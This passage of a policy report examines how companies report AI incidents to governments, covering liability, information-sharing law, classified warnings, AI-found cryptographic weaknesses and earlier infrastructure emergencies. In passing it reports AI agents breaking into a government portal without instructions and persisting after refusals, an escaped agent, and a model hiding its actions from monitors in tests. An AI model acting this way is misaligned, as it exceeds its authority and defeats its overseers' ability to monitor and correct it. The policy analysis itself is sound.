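A company's incident report might become evidence. On 5 November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a task force to organise its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. It is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, which wants companies to report incidents early, according to the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A careful lawyer would therefore ask whether prosecutors will see those reports.

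It is also unclear which laws a developer breaks when its agent hacks somebody. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the main US hacking law, consumer protection rules or new legislation. The hacking law generally punishes intentional break-ins, and nobody at the developers seems to have intended those of 2026. This uncertainty may favour the companies in court, but it makes reporting harder because lawyers cannot say which facts are safe to admit. Victims could also sue the company that made a rogue agent, the one that deployed it or the one it broke into, and a single incident could lead to several lawsuits, according to legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026).

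Reports can also become public. Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, but a court can overrule them. Australia has similar exemptions, but they apply to requests from the public and do not stop the Senate from demanding documents. OpenAI's September email about the Medicare portal was public by November because a senator had asked for it. That email was short, but a useful account of why an agent escaped might describe how the company trains and monitors its models, which its rivals would want to know.

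Companies are not free to share some of the information they hold. The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA advise developers to share transcripts of an agent's actions with victims and suppliers, but those transcripts may contain a customer's data. National Law Review advises companies to check the confidentiality clauses in their contracts before an incident. It also points to a conflict between keeping agents' records as evidence and meeting privacy duties to hold as little personal data as possible.

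The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law from 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store other people's data from volunteering customers' records to a government. There are exceptions, such as when a company believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. The Act does not forbid these companies from giving basic records, such as a name, to a private company. If the invented payments emergency had happened in the United States, the cloud provider could have told the payments network who the invoicing firm was, but it would probably have needed a legal demand before telling the cyber security agency. The 900 pharmacies might have justified an exception, but nobody mentioned them until midnight.

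Companies listed on American stock exchanges must announce a cyber security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. They therefore can't count on months of confidential talks with officials. The attorney general can allow an initial delay of up to 30 days if an announcement would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

### How the protections work

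Most protections limit what officials, courts or competitors may do with a report. They seldom excuse the reported event, so a company can still be liable if somebody proves the same facts with other evidence.

The broadest American example is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" (facts that describe a threat) and "defensive measures" (ways to stop one). Agencies cannot release this material under the Freedom of Information Act, and regulators cannot use it to take action over a company's lawful activities. A company that follows the Act's rules is safe from lawsuits over the sharing and keeps its trade secret protection. CNA noted that the Act also protects companies when they monitor networks for defence, since that monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

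To receive the protection, a company must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The Act overrides other laws that would forbid the sharing, but only for information needed to describe the threat, so a customer's name may or may not qualify. It does not override contracts between companies. A company that sends indicators to the federal government electronically must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's system to be protected from lawsuits. The October practices, however, invite developers to send their accounts of control incidents to centres at NIST and the NSA, and a developer that does so might give up its strongest protection.

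An older programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information, suits longer documents, such as a power company's description of how its control room depends on an AI model. The company submits the document to the Department of Homeland Security and asks for protection. If officials accept it, the document is exempt from federal and state public records laws, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. But the programme covers only what companies volunteer, so it will matter less as more reporting becomes compulsory.

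Australia has had a "limited-use" rule since late 2024. When a company volunteers information about a cyber incident to the Australian Signals Directorate or the National Cyber Security Coordinator, officials can use it to respond but not to enforce most laws against that company. Courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the company. Regulators can still demand the same facts under their own powers, so the rule is weaker than a full safe harbour.

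The rule also protects the company that suffered the incident, so it may not cover a developer whose AI system caused one. OpenAI might not have qualified in the Medicare case because its agent did the harm. It also sent its notice to Services Australia, which is not one of the two offices the rule covers. The Australian review's recommendation to limit how officials can use developers' reports could close both gaps if the coming bill protects developers explicitly and covers reports that go to the wrong agency.

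Officials and companies also use labels that have no legal force. The best known are those of the Traffic Light Protocol, which the sender of a message chooses. Red means only the people in the conversation may know. Amber lets recipients tell colleagues and clients who need the information to protect themselves, and a stricter version excludes clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows sharing with anyone. A developer could mark its account of an escaped agent amber and the agent's internet address green, so that network engineers could block it quickly. The protocol works because people who ignore it stop receiving messages, but a court can still order disclosure.

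### Congress and the December deadline

The 2015 Act was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and Congress had not renewed it by 6 December. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) attributes the date to a stopgap law approved in September. Congress has already let the Act lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

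Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the Act to 2035 through the annual defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The obstacle is Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate homeland security committee and insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Another short-term extension is the most likely outcome, because government funding runs out on the day the Act expires. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described a short-term funding measure as apparently inevitable. Republicans lose their Senate majority in January, and Paul will lose the chair with it, so a long renewal may become easier.

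If the Act lapses, its protections continue for information that companies shared before the deadline. A developer's warning to a rival would be protected if sent on 10 December but not on 14 December. Companies could still share information after the deadline, and many probably would, but their lawyers would first have to assess the risk of each message, which would slow sharing in an emergency.

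### Threats without an attacker

Even if Congress renews the Act, it may not fit AI incidents well. The Act defines a cyber security threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. An indicator is information needed to describe such a threat, and the Act's examples include a security flaw, a way of exploiting one and the harm an incident caused.

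This wording does not require a human attacker. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* quotes similar language from the 2022 reporting law, which covers events that jeopardise a system "without lawful authority". An AI agent can also lack that authority. No court appears to have ruled on the point, so the table gives only a plausible reading of the 2015 Act.

| Event | Does the definition of an indicator fit? |
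|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a government web portal without instructions | Probably. The flaw and the way of using it count, whoever used them |
| A hidden command on a web page makes an agent leak data | Yes. This is an ordinary attack with an unusual tool |
| Invoicing agents flood a payments network with retries | Probably, since the network becomes unavailable, though a lawyer could dispute that a retry is an "unauthorized effort" |
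| A model sends the police an invented murder tip | Probably not. The form worked as intended and no security measure failed |
| A chatbot helps someone to make a biological weapon | Probably not. The harm is not to a computer system |
| A developer's tests show that a model hides its actions from its monitors | Unclear. It depends on whether the monitors count as security controls |

The Act therefore covers most of the break-ins of 2026, but it is poorly suited to sharing the explanation that other developers most need to prevent a repeat. It protects information "necessary to describe or identify" a threat. The flaw in the Medicare portal clearly meets that test, but the reasoning that led the agent to keep trying after several refusals, or the training that encouraged it, may not. Congress could settle the matter by adding control incidents and near-misses to the definition when it next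 renews the Act. Extending it to 2035 without that change might leave the problem in place for nine years.

### Whom the November advice protects

On 12 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force discussed reducing companies' legal risk so that they would report more. Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies would benefit. CNA, carrying a Reuters report based on an official statement, described options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers, which are potential victims, to disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also described relief for victims, reporting that the task force was encouraging regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed.

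An unnamed official told Eastland (2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*) that the task force had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer. Eastland reported that the aim was to get AI companies to report critical incidents, and called the move a turnaround because the task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences in October.

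The evidence for relief for victims is better, since two of the accounts mention it, including the one based on an official statement. The case for it is also obvious, because a hospital that had reasonable defences in 2025 may not withstand an AI system that finds new flaws every night. Relief for developers would need a different justification, because developers control the systems that cause the harm. They would be unwise to rely on such relief until an agency puts it in writing.

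In either case, the advice has limited effect. According to EconoTimes, the task force discussed approaches but adopted no rule or new legal protection. Federal agencies can decide not to punish a company, but they cannot stop its customers from suing, and states can still act. California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

Legal protection for companies that report incidents can also go too far. A promise not to punish the incident at all removes a reason to prevent it, and a hospital that never changed its default passwords would benefit as much as a careful one. A narrower promise, not to punish a company for what its report contains, would still remove a reason to keep quiet. This seems much better, particularly if it applies only to companies that report promptly. It would still leave a developer exposed to private lawsuits, so Congress might have to extend it to those if officials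 find that companies remain silent.

### What officials cannot tell companies

Governments classify information partly to protect their sources. Suppose a spy agency intercepts a call and learns that a foreign group has stolen part of a developer's model. If the agency tells the developer's whole security team, the group may notice the reaction, guess that its calls are being intercepted and change phones. The agency then loses a source that might have warned it about the next theft. People normally need a security clearance to receive classified information, and they must also need it for their work.

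The main remedy is to give some of the company's staff security clearances in advance. An agency sponsors them, and investigators check their finances, foreign contacts and past. That can take months, so a government has to choose people before it knows what the emergency will be. In the United States, applicants generally have to be citizens, and a company that wants to store classified documents must also satisfy officials about its foreign owners. Leading AI developers employ many foreign researchers, so the person who best understands a failing model may not qualify. In June, an order barring Anthropic's foreign staff from two of its models similarly excluded people who might have fixed them.

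*AI Security Priorities*, which draws on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 specialists, ranks better sharing of information and incidents as its second most important proposal. It recommends that governments share classified warnings about threats with AI laboratories and adapt staff vetting to the sensitive work done there. Several of its writers sell security services to AI companies, but these two proposals still seem sensible.

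Officials can also give a one-time briefing to someone without a full clearance. The person signs a secrecy agreement, hears the information and gives up access afterwards. In 2018 American agencies briefed state election officials this way about foreign threats to voting. This is much faster than granting a full clearance, but a cloud provider's chief executive might learn that a particular customer is dangerous and be unable to tell the engineers why they should cut it off.

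Removing the secret from the message is often better. Intelligence reports sometimes have a "tear line", with the sources and methods above it and a version for wider release below. For the stolen model, the lower part might tell the developer to replace the passwords for one storage system that night. The security team can act on this without knowing about the telephone call. But if the official writing the lower part is unsure what would reveal the source, they may remove the detail that makes the warning useful.

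Officials also have to decide which companies to tell. A cloud provider that hears about a flaw a week before its competitors can repair its systems and then advertise its better security. Its staff could also use the information to trade shares. Governments can reduce the advantage by simultaneously warning every company that has to act, and by telling those they brief early not to trade. They cannot remove it, because information given to everyone is no longer secret.

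### Sharing between competitors

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and it treats some exchanges of information as signs of such an agreement. Sharing details of a jailbreak carries little legal risk. The American competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing about cyber threats was unlikely to cause legal problems, and the 2015 Act exempts companies from competition law when they exchange threat indicators or help each other with a threat. The exemption does not cover prices, customer lists or plans for future products. The Frontier Model Forum's lawyers set similar limits in its sharing agreement.

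Joint action is harder than sharing information. Suppose three developers discover on a Friday that their customers' trading agents are reacting to each other and driving down a currency, and they agree to suspend the agents until Monday. That is an agreement among competitors to withdraw a product, and a customer who loses money may sue all three. Each developer could lawfully stop its own agents after hearing the facts, but the first to stop would lose customers to the others, so each has a reason to wait.

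A government order to all three would solve this. The US Defense Production Act also allows the government to arrange voluntary agreements that give companies a defence against competition claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency took months to set one up for medical supplies in 2020. Australia's competition regulator took only days that March to give supermarkets temporary permission to coordinate supplies. Even a few days would be too slow for the trading agents, so an AI crisis plan could include terms that a regulator has already approved and that a minister can activate by telephone.

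### The cryptography discoveries

In late 2026 a case involving encryption tested almost all of these rules together. Banks, websites and governments rely on encryption to scramble data so that only the intended reader can recover it. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used on the internet. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

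*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported private talks, going back to the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the NIST centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The NSA then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research, according to a New York Times report summarised in HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*. The agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team that coordinated closely with it. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results, and that it was unclear whether every company had paused. The joint statement did not mention a pause. The companies said they had restricted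 access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

It makes sense that the agency asked, because under long-standing American rules the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A private laboratory's discovery does not normally become secret just because it is dangerous. The companies' cooperation therefore seems to have been largely voluntary, which supports the case for partnership. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this because the companies also said they would not publish exactly when they made the discoveries.

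The public learned about this in a confusing week. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published a separate and much less worrying result about post-quantum encryption. On Wednesday, the NSA said that discoveries by AI companies posed "a significant threat" and urged the owners of classified systems to change their encryption faster. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said that recent advances did not present an "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements, according to The Business Times' *‘Do not ignore this’*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that the company had been briefed on the matter, which was urgent, but could not give details yet.

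Bitcoin fell close to a two-year low, according to The Business Times, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that shares in cyber security companies soared. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare and Oracle had also been told, according to a Financial Times report in HeadTopics. There is no evidence that anyone at those companies traded on the news, but the market's reaction shows how much advance knowledge could be worth. Companies were also pressing the government for more details.

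### The argument against secrecy

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) objected that the people who could explain the danger were silent, though he understood that they were sworn to secrecy and would lose access to the information if they spoke. NIST, which sets civilian encryption standards, issued only one statement that week, and it named no algorithms. This left everyone else to work from fragments that might be wrong.

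Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research. She argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If other researchers can find the same weakness, a pause only delays the defenders. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the point holds regardless, because OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses independently of each other.

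Keeping the method of attack secret is easier to defend than keeping the affected systems secret. A hospital needs to know which parts of its encryption to replace first, but not how to break them. However, naming a weak algorithm shows an attacker with a capable AI model where to look. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA compromised by telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some widely used for websites, without saying which of them the discoveries affected. The guidance was aimed mainly at classified and military systems, so it gave hospitals little help.

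The length of the secrecy also matters. Security researchers commonly withhold a flaw for a few months while a software company repairs it, but changing encryption takes much longer. OpenAI and Anthropic, large technology companies that have known about the problem from the start, do not expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption until the first half of 2027. Anthropic has published similar work when no system in use was at risk, as in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

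Secrecy can also hide how a government uses its power. VandeHei reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Some of those decisions may have been good, but a developer that disagrees cannot easily say so in public, and other countries cannot tell whether a model they rely on has a known danger.

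Independent experts can check such claims without everything being published. Anthropic worked with 21 cryptographers to review its advances, according to the Hindustan Times article *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*. A government could ask a similar group to check whether a threat is real and whether the advice matches it. The group would be more convincing if neither the company nor the NSA had chosen all its members.

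### Leaks from trusted partners

The main security objection to wider sharing is that somebody will leak. Microsoft had a leak in 2012 from a programme that gives trusted security companies early details of flaws in its software so that they can protect their customers. That March Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows, and within days code for exploiting the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised his own test data in the code. Microsoft concluded that a Chinese member of the programme, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, had broken its confidentiality agreement, and expelled the company.

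A partner may also be under pressure that the others cannot see. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to the government within 48 hours, so a Chinese firm could pass on a secret by obeying the law. Senior people can be targets too. US intelligence officials had concluded that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset, according to a New York Times report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has shown that Huang leaked anything, but he had signed the White House accord and is the kind of person a government would want at a crisis meeting.

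Supporters of sharing can reply that secrets kept inside government can still be stolen. The NSA kept a Windows flaw secret to use in its own hacking, and someone stole the tool that exploited it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency, and two months later the WannaCry attack used the flaw to disable computers in British hospitals. If Microsoft had known years earlier, many more of those computers would probably have had the patch. In the cryptography case, the secrets began inside the companies, so keeping officials' warnings from them would protect very little.

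Microsoft also kept its programme going after 2012. In 2025, after investigating whether another leak had helped hackers attack its SharePoint software, it stopped giving some Chinese members working examples of attacks and sent them written descriptions instead. Governments could likewise vary the detail in their warnings by recipient. A developer's cleared staff might see how an attack works, a cloud provider would learn which machines to isolate, and a hospital would get an instruction and a telephone number. A leak of the hospital's message would tell an attacker very little. Most AI control incidents should need even less secrecy, since responders first need to know whose agent it is and how to stop it.

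## What past infrastructure emergencies show

Most arguments about AI emergencies concern events that have not happened yet, but governments have relied on private companies in many other emergencies, and official inquiries have recorded what each side knew and when. CrowdStrike found its fault in under two hours, while BP and the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant spent weeks unable to see what was happening inside their own equipment. Cooperation with government also went worst in those two cases.

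### When the company at fault joins the meeting

At 2.09 pm Sydney time on Friday 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its customers' Windows computers. The update contained one more input than the software had a rule for, and the company's checks missed the mismatch, according to its testimony in the House Homeland Security Committee's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). About 8.5 million computers crashed and could not restart properly. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals cancelled operations and shops closed. One insurer put the losses at $5.4 billion.

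CrowdStrike sent out repair instructions within an hour and a half, and Australia's National Coordination Mechanism met that evening and again the next morning. The home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, also spoke to the company several times. On Saturday she could therefore tell the public that nobody had attacked the country, that a fix was available and that criminals were posing as CrowdStrike staff to steal bank details. The Australian Department of Home Affairs (2024) transcript shows how much a government gains from an early, reliable diagnosis. The minister in the invented payments emergency, who had no such diagnosis, announced a cyber attack that had not happened.

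Repairs were slow because staff had to go to each crashed machine, and some machines needed up to 15 restarts, iTnews' *Gov anticipates 'one or two weeks' of residual issues* reported. CrowdStrike told the mechanism's Sunday meeting that it and Microsoft were close to releasing an automatic fix, according to Cyber Daily's *National Coordination Mechanism continues to meet over CrowdStrike outage*. This helped other companies decide whether to keep sending staff to fix machines by hand. The supermarkets told the same meeting that there were no food shortages, and O'Neil passed this on and asked people not to stockpile. The mechanism met eight times, according to NEMA.

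In the United States, CrowdStrike already belonged to a partnership that CISA runs with technology companies. CISA (2024) says it worked with the company to brief more than 1,000 representatives of federal agencies. The ISAC for state and local governments held an emergency call on the day of the outage and arranged for CrowdStrike's technology chief to speak to its members, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*.

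O'Neil refused to discuss blame or compensation that weekend and said those questions should wait. This probably made the meetings easier, although CrowdStrike had strong reasons to attend anyway. Its customers knew whose software had failed, and it needed them back online. Taking part did not protect it later. Shareholders and stranded airline passengers sued, and Delta Air Lines claimed a loss of $500 million, according to BBC News' *CrowdStrike boss apologises for global IT outage* (2024). The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission later asked for information, SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike faces federal scrutiny following global Windows outage* (2025) reported. A lawyer for the next company in this position may cite these lawsuits and inquiries and advise saying less.

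CrowdStrike now releases such updates to small groups of machines first and lets customers control when they receive them. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out at the House hearing that Symantec, another security company, crashed its customers' computers in 2007 and then adopted gradual releases and automatic reversal. CrowdStrike could have copied those precautions years before its own failure.

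The case is encouraging, but it was an easy test. The ANU Policy Brief *What policymakers can learn from the CrowdStrike global IT outage* praised the mechanism's performance but noted that the outage had hardly affected telecommunications. The vendor also knew the cause, had a remedy and wanted everyone to have it.

### Who decides to switch off

On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline's staff shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the eastern United States as a precaution, without asking the government. Criminals had locked the company's business computers and demanded a ransom, after getting in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Nobody knew whether they had also reached the separate systems that ran the pipeline.

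Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, Joseph Blount, said that the staff who shut down the pipeline had done "what they were trained to do", according to *Colonial Pipeline CEO Testifies Multiple Times Before Congress After Shutdown*. The company authorises its staff to stop work when they see a threat. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) records Blount telling senators that even a 1% chance of a compromised control system justified the shutdown. By the time of that hearing, investigators had found no sign that the attackers had reached the control system.

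The pipeline carried about 45% of the East Coast's fuel and did not restart until the following Wednesday. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel. The employees who stopped the pipeline could not have weighed those effects, and waiting for someone who could would have given the attackers more time. It seems right to let the people closest to a system stop it, as long as they tell the government at once so that officials can prepare for the shortage.

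Colonial also decided on its own to pay a ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million. Blount understood this to be the company's decision, knew that the FBI advised against paying, and kept the payment as quiet as possible. The attackers' key did not work perfectly, and a month later Colonial was still restoring finance systems. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins.

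Colonial Pipeline called the FBI within hours of discovering the attack, and the FBI brought CISA into a call that afternoon. CISA's acting director, Brandon Wales, told a Senate committee the following Tuesday that CISA was still waiting for technical details and that he did not think Colonial would have contacted it otherwise, according to Utility Dive. Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, disputed that. Either way, CISA was responsible for warning other pipeline companies but depended on the FBI to tell it about the attack.

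Communication about fuel supplies worked better. The White House made the Energy Department the single channel between Colonial and the agencies dealing with supply and repair. Blount briefed them all together at least once a day, at 5 pm. He found that the joint call also saved time because, when an official asked something the company could not know yet, a specialist from another agency would often explain why. Officials relaxed the limits on truck drivers' hours and loads so that more fuel could travel by road.

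Before the attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which oversees pipeline security, had offered Colonial a voluntary review, but Colonial put it off because of COVID-19 and an office move. Within weeks of the attack, the agency ordered pipeline companies to report cyber attacks to CISA, name a security coordinator and check their defences for gaps. Congress then passed the 2022 reporting law.

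### A fire that changed the law, and a fire the law missed

South Korea extended its disaster law to data centres after a fire at one disrupted much of the country's communication. On 15 October 2022, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in the basement of a data centre in Pangyo, near Seoul, owned by the company SK C&C. Kakao, whose messaging app almost everyone in South Korea uses, kept about 32,000 servers there. Firefighters needed to use water, so SK C&C cut power to the whole site about an hour and a half after the fire began.

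Text messages returned after about ten hours, but Kakao needed 127.5 hours to restore everything, including its taxi and payment services. The Ministry of Science and ICT reported that December that Kakao had standby copies of its systems elsewhere, but the tool for activating them was backed up only inside the Pangyo building. Naver, a search company that rented space in the same data centre, had spread its services more widely and restored them in 20 minutes to 12 hours. The ministry also found that SK C&C had not fully separated some backup power equipment from the batteries and had never drilled for a fire like this one.

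During the outage the ministry could summon both companies and urge them to hurry, but it had little legal power over them. The disaster law for communications covered telephone companies and broadcasters. A 2020 bill to add data centres had failed after critics called it duplicate regulation. The National Assembly passed the change less than two months after the outage. Since July 2023 the largest data centre operators and online platforms have had to prepare disaster plans, which the ministry checks. For platforms, the threshold is an average of 10 million daily users or 2% of the country's internet traffic.

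On 26 September 2025, another lithium-ion battery caught fire, this time in the government's own data centre in Daejeon, while workers were preparing to move it. The National Information Resources Service, which runs the centre, shut down 647 government systems, including mobile identity cards and the post office's banking service. Officials later raised the number to 709, because the fire had disabled the system that held the full list. The fire also destroyed a shared drive on which civil servants had stored about 858 terabytes of files, with no outside copy. Restoring the services took until well into November.

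The 2022 reform did not help in Daejeon because it applied to companies and not to the agency, so the fire there does not show how well the new rules work at companies that have to follow them. After the Kakao fire, the agency's head had said that Daejeon could recover from a disaster within three hours, but no law required anyone outside the agency to check. The interior ministry oversees the agency and also leads the national response to disasters, so it had to manage an emergency for which it was partly responsible.

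Past infrastructure emergencies show the danger of writing a rule for one type of owner. Governments are buying AI systems and building data centres for them, and a law that covers only commercial operators would leave out these government systems and sites. Officials also need a list of what runs in each data centre, with a copy stored elsewhere.

### When the government needs the company's numbers

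American officials needed BP to stop the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and relied too long on an estimate of its size that suited BP. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. It sank two days later, and oil poured from BP's well about 1,500 metres below the surface.

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, American law made BP a "responsible party", which had to pay for the response and help carry it out under the Coast Guard's direction. Officials and BP staff worked in the same command centres. The government had ships and authority, but only the oil industry had machines that could work on a well that deep. Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response, told reporters that pushing BP aside would raise the question of what to replace it with.

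The first official estimate of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon leak was 1,000 barrels a day. On 28 April the government raised it to 5,000, based on a rough calculation by one of its scientists, and kept that figure for almost a month. Outside experts thought it was far too low. BP was slow to release video of the leak. When it published a short clip in May, an engineer at Purdue University used it to calculate a flow of around 70,000 barrels a day. The government then set up a group of government and academic scientists, who eventually estimated that the flow had started at 62,000 barrels a day and fallen to 53,000.

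BP's fines depended partly on the number of barrels spilled, so it had a reason to prefer a low estimate. In 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by withholding its engineers' higher estimates. A federal judge later put the total at 4 million barrels, between BP's figure and the government's 4.9 million.

The low official estimate of the flow affected the response. On 26 May BP began pumping heavy mud into the well to force the oil back down. According to the Justice Department, BP's engineers had already concluded that this was unlikely to work if more than 15,000 barrels a day were escaping. The official estimate was still 5,000 when the attempt began. The attempt failed. The presidential commission on the spill found that the low estimates also damaged public trust in the government.

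Outside expertise worked much better when the experts had BP's data. On 15 July BP closed a new cap on the well. BP and the government's scientists had agreed beforehand that a pressure above 7,500 pounds per square inch would mean the well was sound, and that a pressure below 6,000 would mean it was leaking underground and they should reopen it. The reading fell in between, and many government scientists wanted to reopen the well. Paul Hsieh of the US Geological Survey received a mobile phone photograph of the pressure data, worked through the night and showed that a sound well in a partly emptied reservoir would produce the same reading. The cap stayed shut, and no more oil escaped.

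In 2010 BP took 87 days to stop the Deepwater Horizon oil leak, partly because engineers had to design and build the equipment while the oil was flowing. Afterwards the US government split up the agency that had both promoted and policed offshore drilling, and required companies to show that they could get containment equipment quickly. Several oil companies jointly paid to keep caps ready for use.

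### When the prime minister's office cannot reach the plant

Officials and the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not share a working headquarters until the fourth day after the 2011 tsunami. An earthquake and then the tsunami cut the plant's power on 11 March, and three reactors overheated and melted down. The power failure also knocked out many of the instruments, and for hours staff wrongly believed that an emergency cooling system was working at reactor 1.

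Japan had planned for officials and TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, to work together in an emergency at a centre about 5 kilometres from the plant. The 2011 earthquake disrupted the centre's power and communications, and staff later had to leave because of radiation. Prime Minister Naoto Kan instead ran much of the response from his office. A senior TEPCO adviser there, Ichiro Takekuro, had to telephone the company for answers and often could not get them. TEPCO's headquarters had a working video link to the plant throughout, but the prime minister's office did not know about it.

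Kan flew to the plant on the morning of 12 March to find out why workers had not released the pressure in reactor 1. That afternoon the reactor building exploded, and Kan's office learned of it from television. In the evening Takekuro rang the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, and told him to stop pumping seawater into the reactor because the prime minister had not yet approved it. Yoshida quietly told the worker in charge to ignore the order, then gave it loudly enough for headquarters to hear. The workers kept pumping, which was the right decision.

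Early on 15 March, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, asked ministers about pulling staff out. They thought he meant everyone, but TEPCO has always said it meant only people who were not needed. Japan's parliamentary commission found no sign that the company had planned a full withdrawal, and blamed Shimizu's vague wording for much of the confusion. Kan went to TEPCO's headquarters before dawn and set up a joint command. Communication improved once officials there could see the video link and question engineers directly.

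TEPCO also avoided the word "meltdown" for two months. In 2016 an outside panel hired by the company found that Shimizu had told staff not to use it. Under its own manual, TEPCO could have declared a meltdown by 14 March. The government withheld information too. Its computer forecasts of where the radiation would travel did not reach the people planning the evacuation in time, and some residents moved to areas with more fallout.

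Japan then replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one. The law still lets the prime minister give orders in a nuclear emergency, but he or she can no longer overrule the regulator on technical judgements about the reactor. The change addresses the seawater dispute, in which an adviser tried to stop the seawater injection, the correct action, because he was waiting for a politician's approval.

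### When coordination networks are built

In Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) concluded that a crisis speeds up the use of existing institutions and rarely creates them from nothing. Mengesha and colleagues relied on this report for a slightly different point, warning that governments tend to build their response networks during an emergency.

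In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff, the legal powers and a shared understanding of how a bank failure spreads. They moved quickly, and the new Financial Stability Board grew out of an older forum. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was only months old when WannaCry struck in 2017, but companies and officials respected its technical knowledge, and much of the useful contact between them was informal. The response to COVID-19 had no such foundation. The World Health Organization could not make countries cooperate, and governments argued about where the disease had come from and whose experts to believe.

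WannaCry also shows the limits of a good network of contacts. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice had not reached them in time. An independent researcher stopped the attack by buying an internet address that the malware was checking. A government is unlikely to have somebody like that on its contact list, so it needs a way for people it doesn't know to reach it.

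Chatham House mostly studied what makes lasting international rules possible after a disaster, rather than what limits the damage on the first night. Its conclusion still fits the CrowdStrike outage and the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, when officials and companies used contacts they already had. Fukushima also shows the need for a backup, because Japan had built its emergency centre in advance but had no good substitute when it failed.

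According to the report, countries cooperate best when the cause is clear, the harm falls on all the major powers and people trust the relevant experts. They cooperate worst when the origin is disputed and they can blame someone. An AI emergency with an unexplained cause and an American or Chinese developer could easily resemble COVID-19 more than the banking crisis.

### How far the precedents carry over

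Infrastructure faults usually happen in one place, to physical equipment that the owner understands. An inspector can visit a burnt battery room, and everyone knows which country it is in. A misbehaving AI model may be running in a dozen countries, and its developer may be unable to explain its behaviour.

The contrast is weaker than it appears, because the CrowdStrike fault was neither local nor physical, BP could not measure its own leak, and TEPCO could not tell how much water was in its reactors. The table compares how long it took to get a reliable account of each problem with how long it took to end the disruption or bring the danger under control.

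| Case | Reliable account of the problem | End of the main disruption or danger |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Under 90 minutes | About 99% of affected machines back within ten days |
| Colonial Pipeline | Hours for the attack itself; longer to check the control systems | Five days to restart the pipeline |
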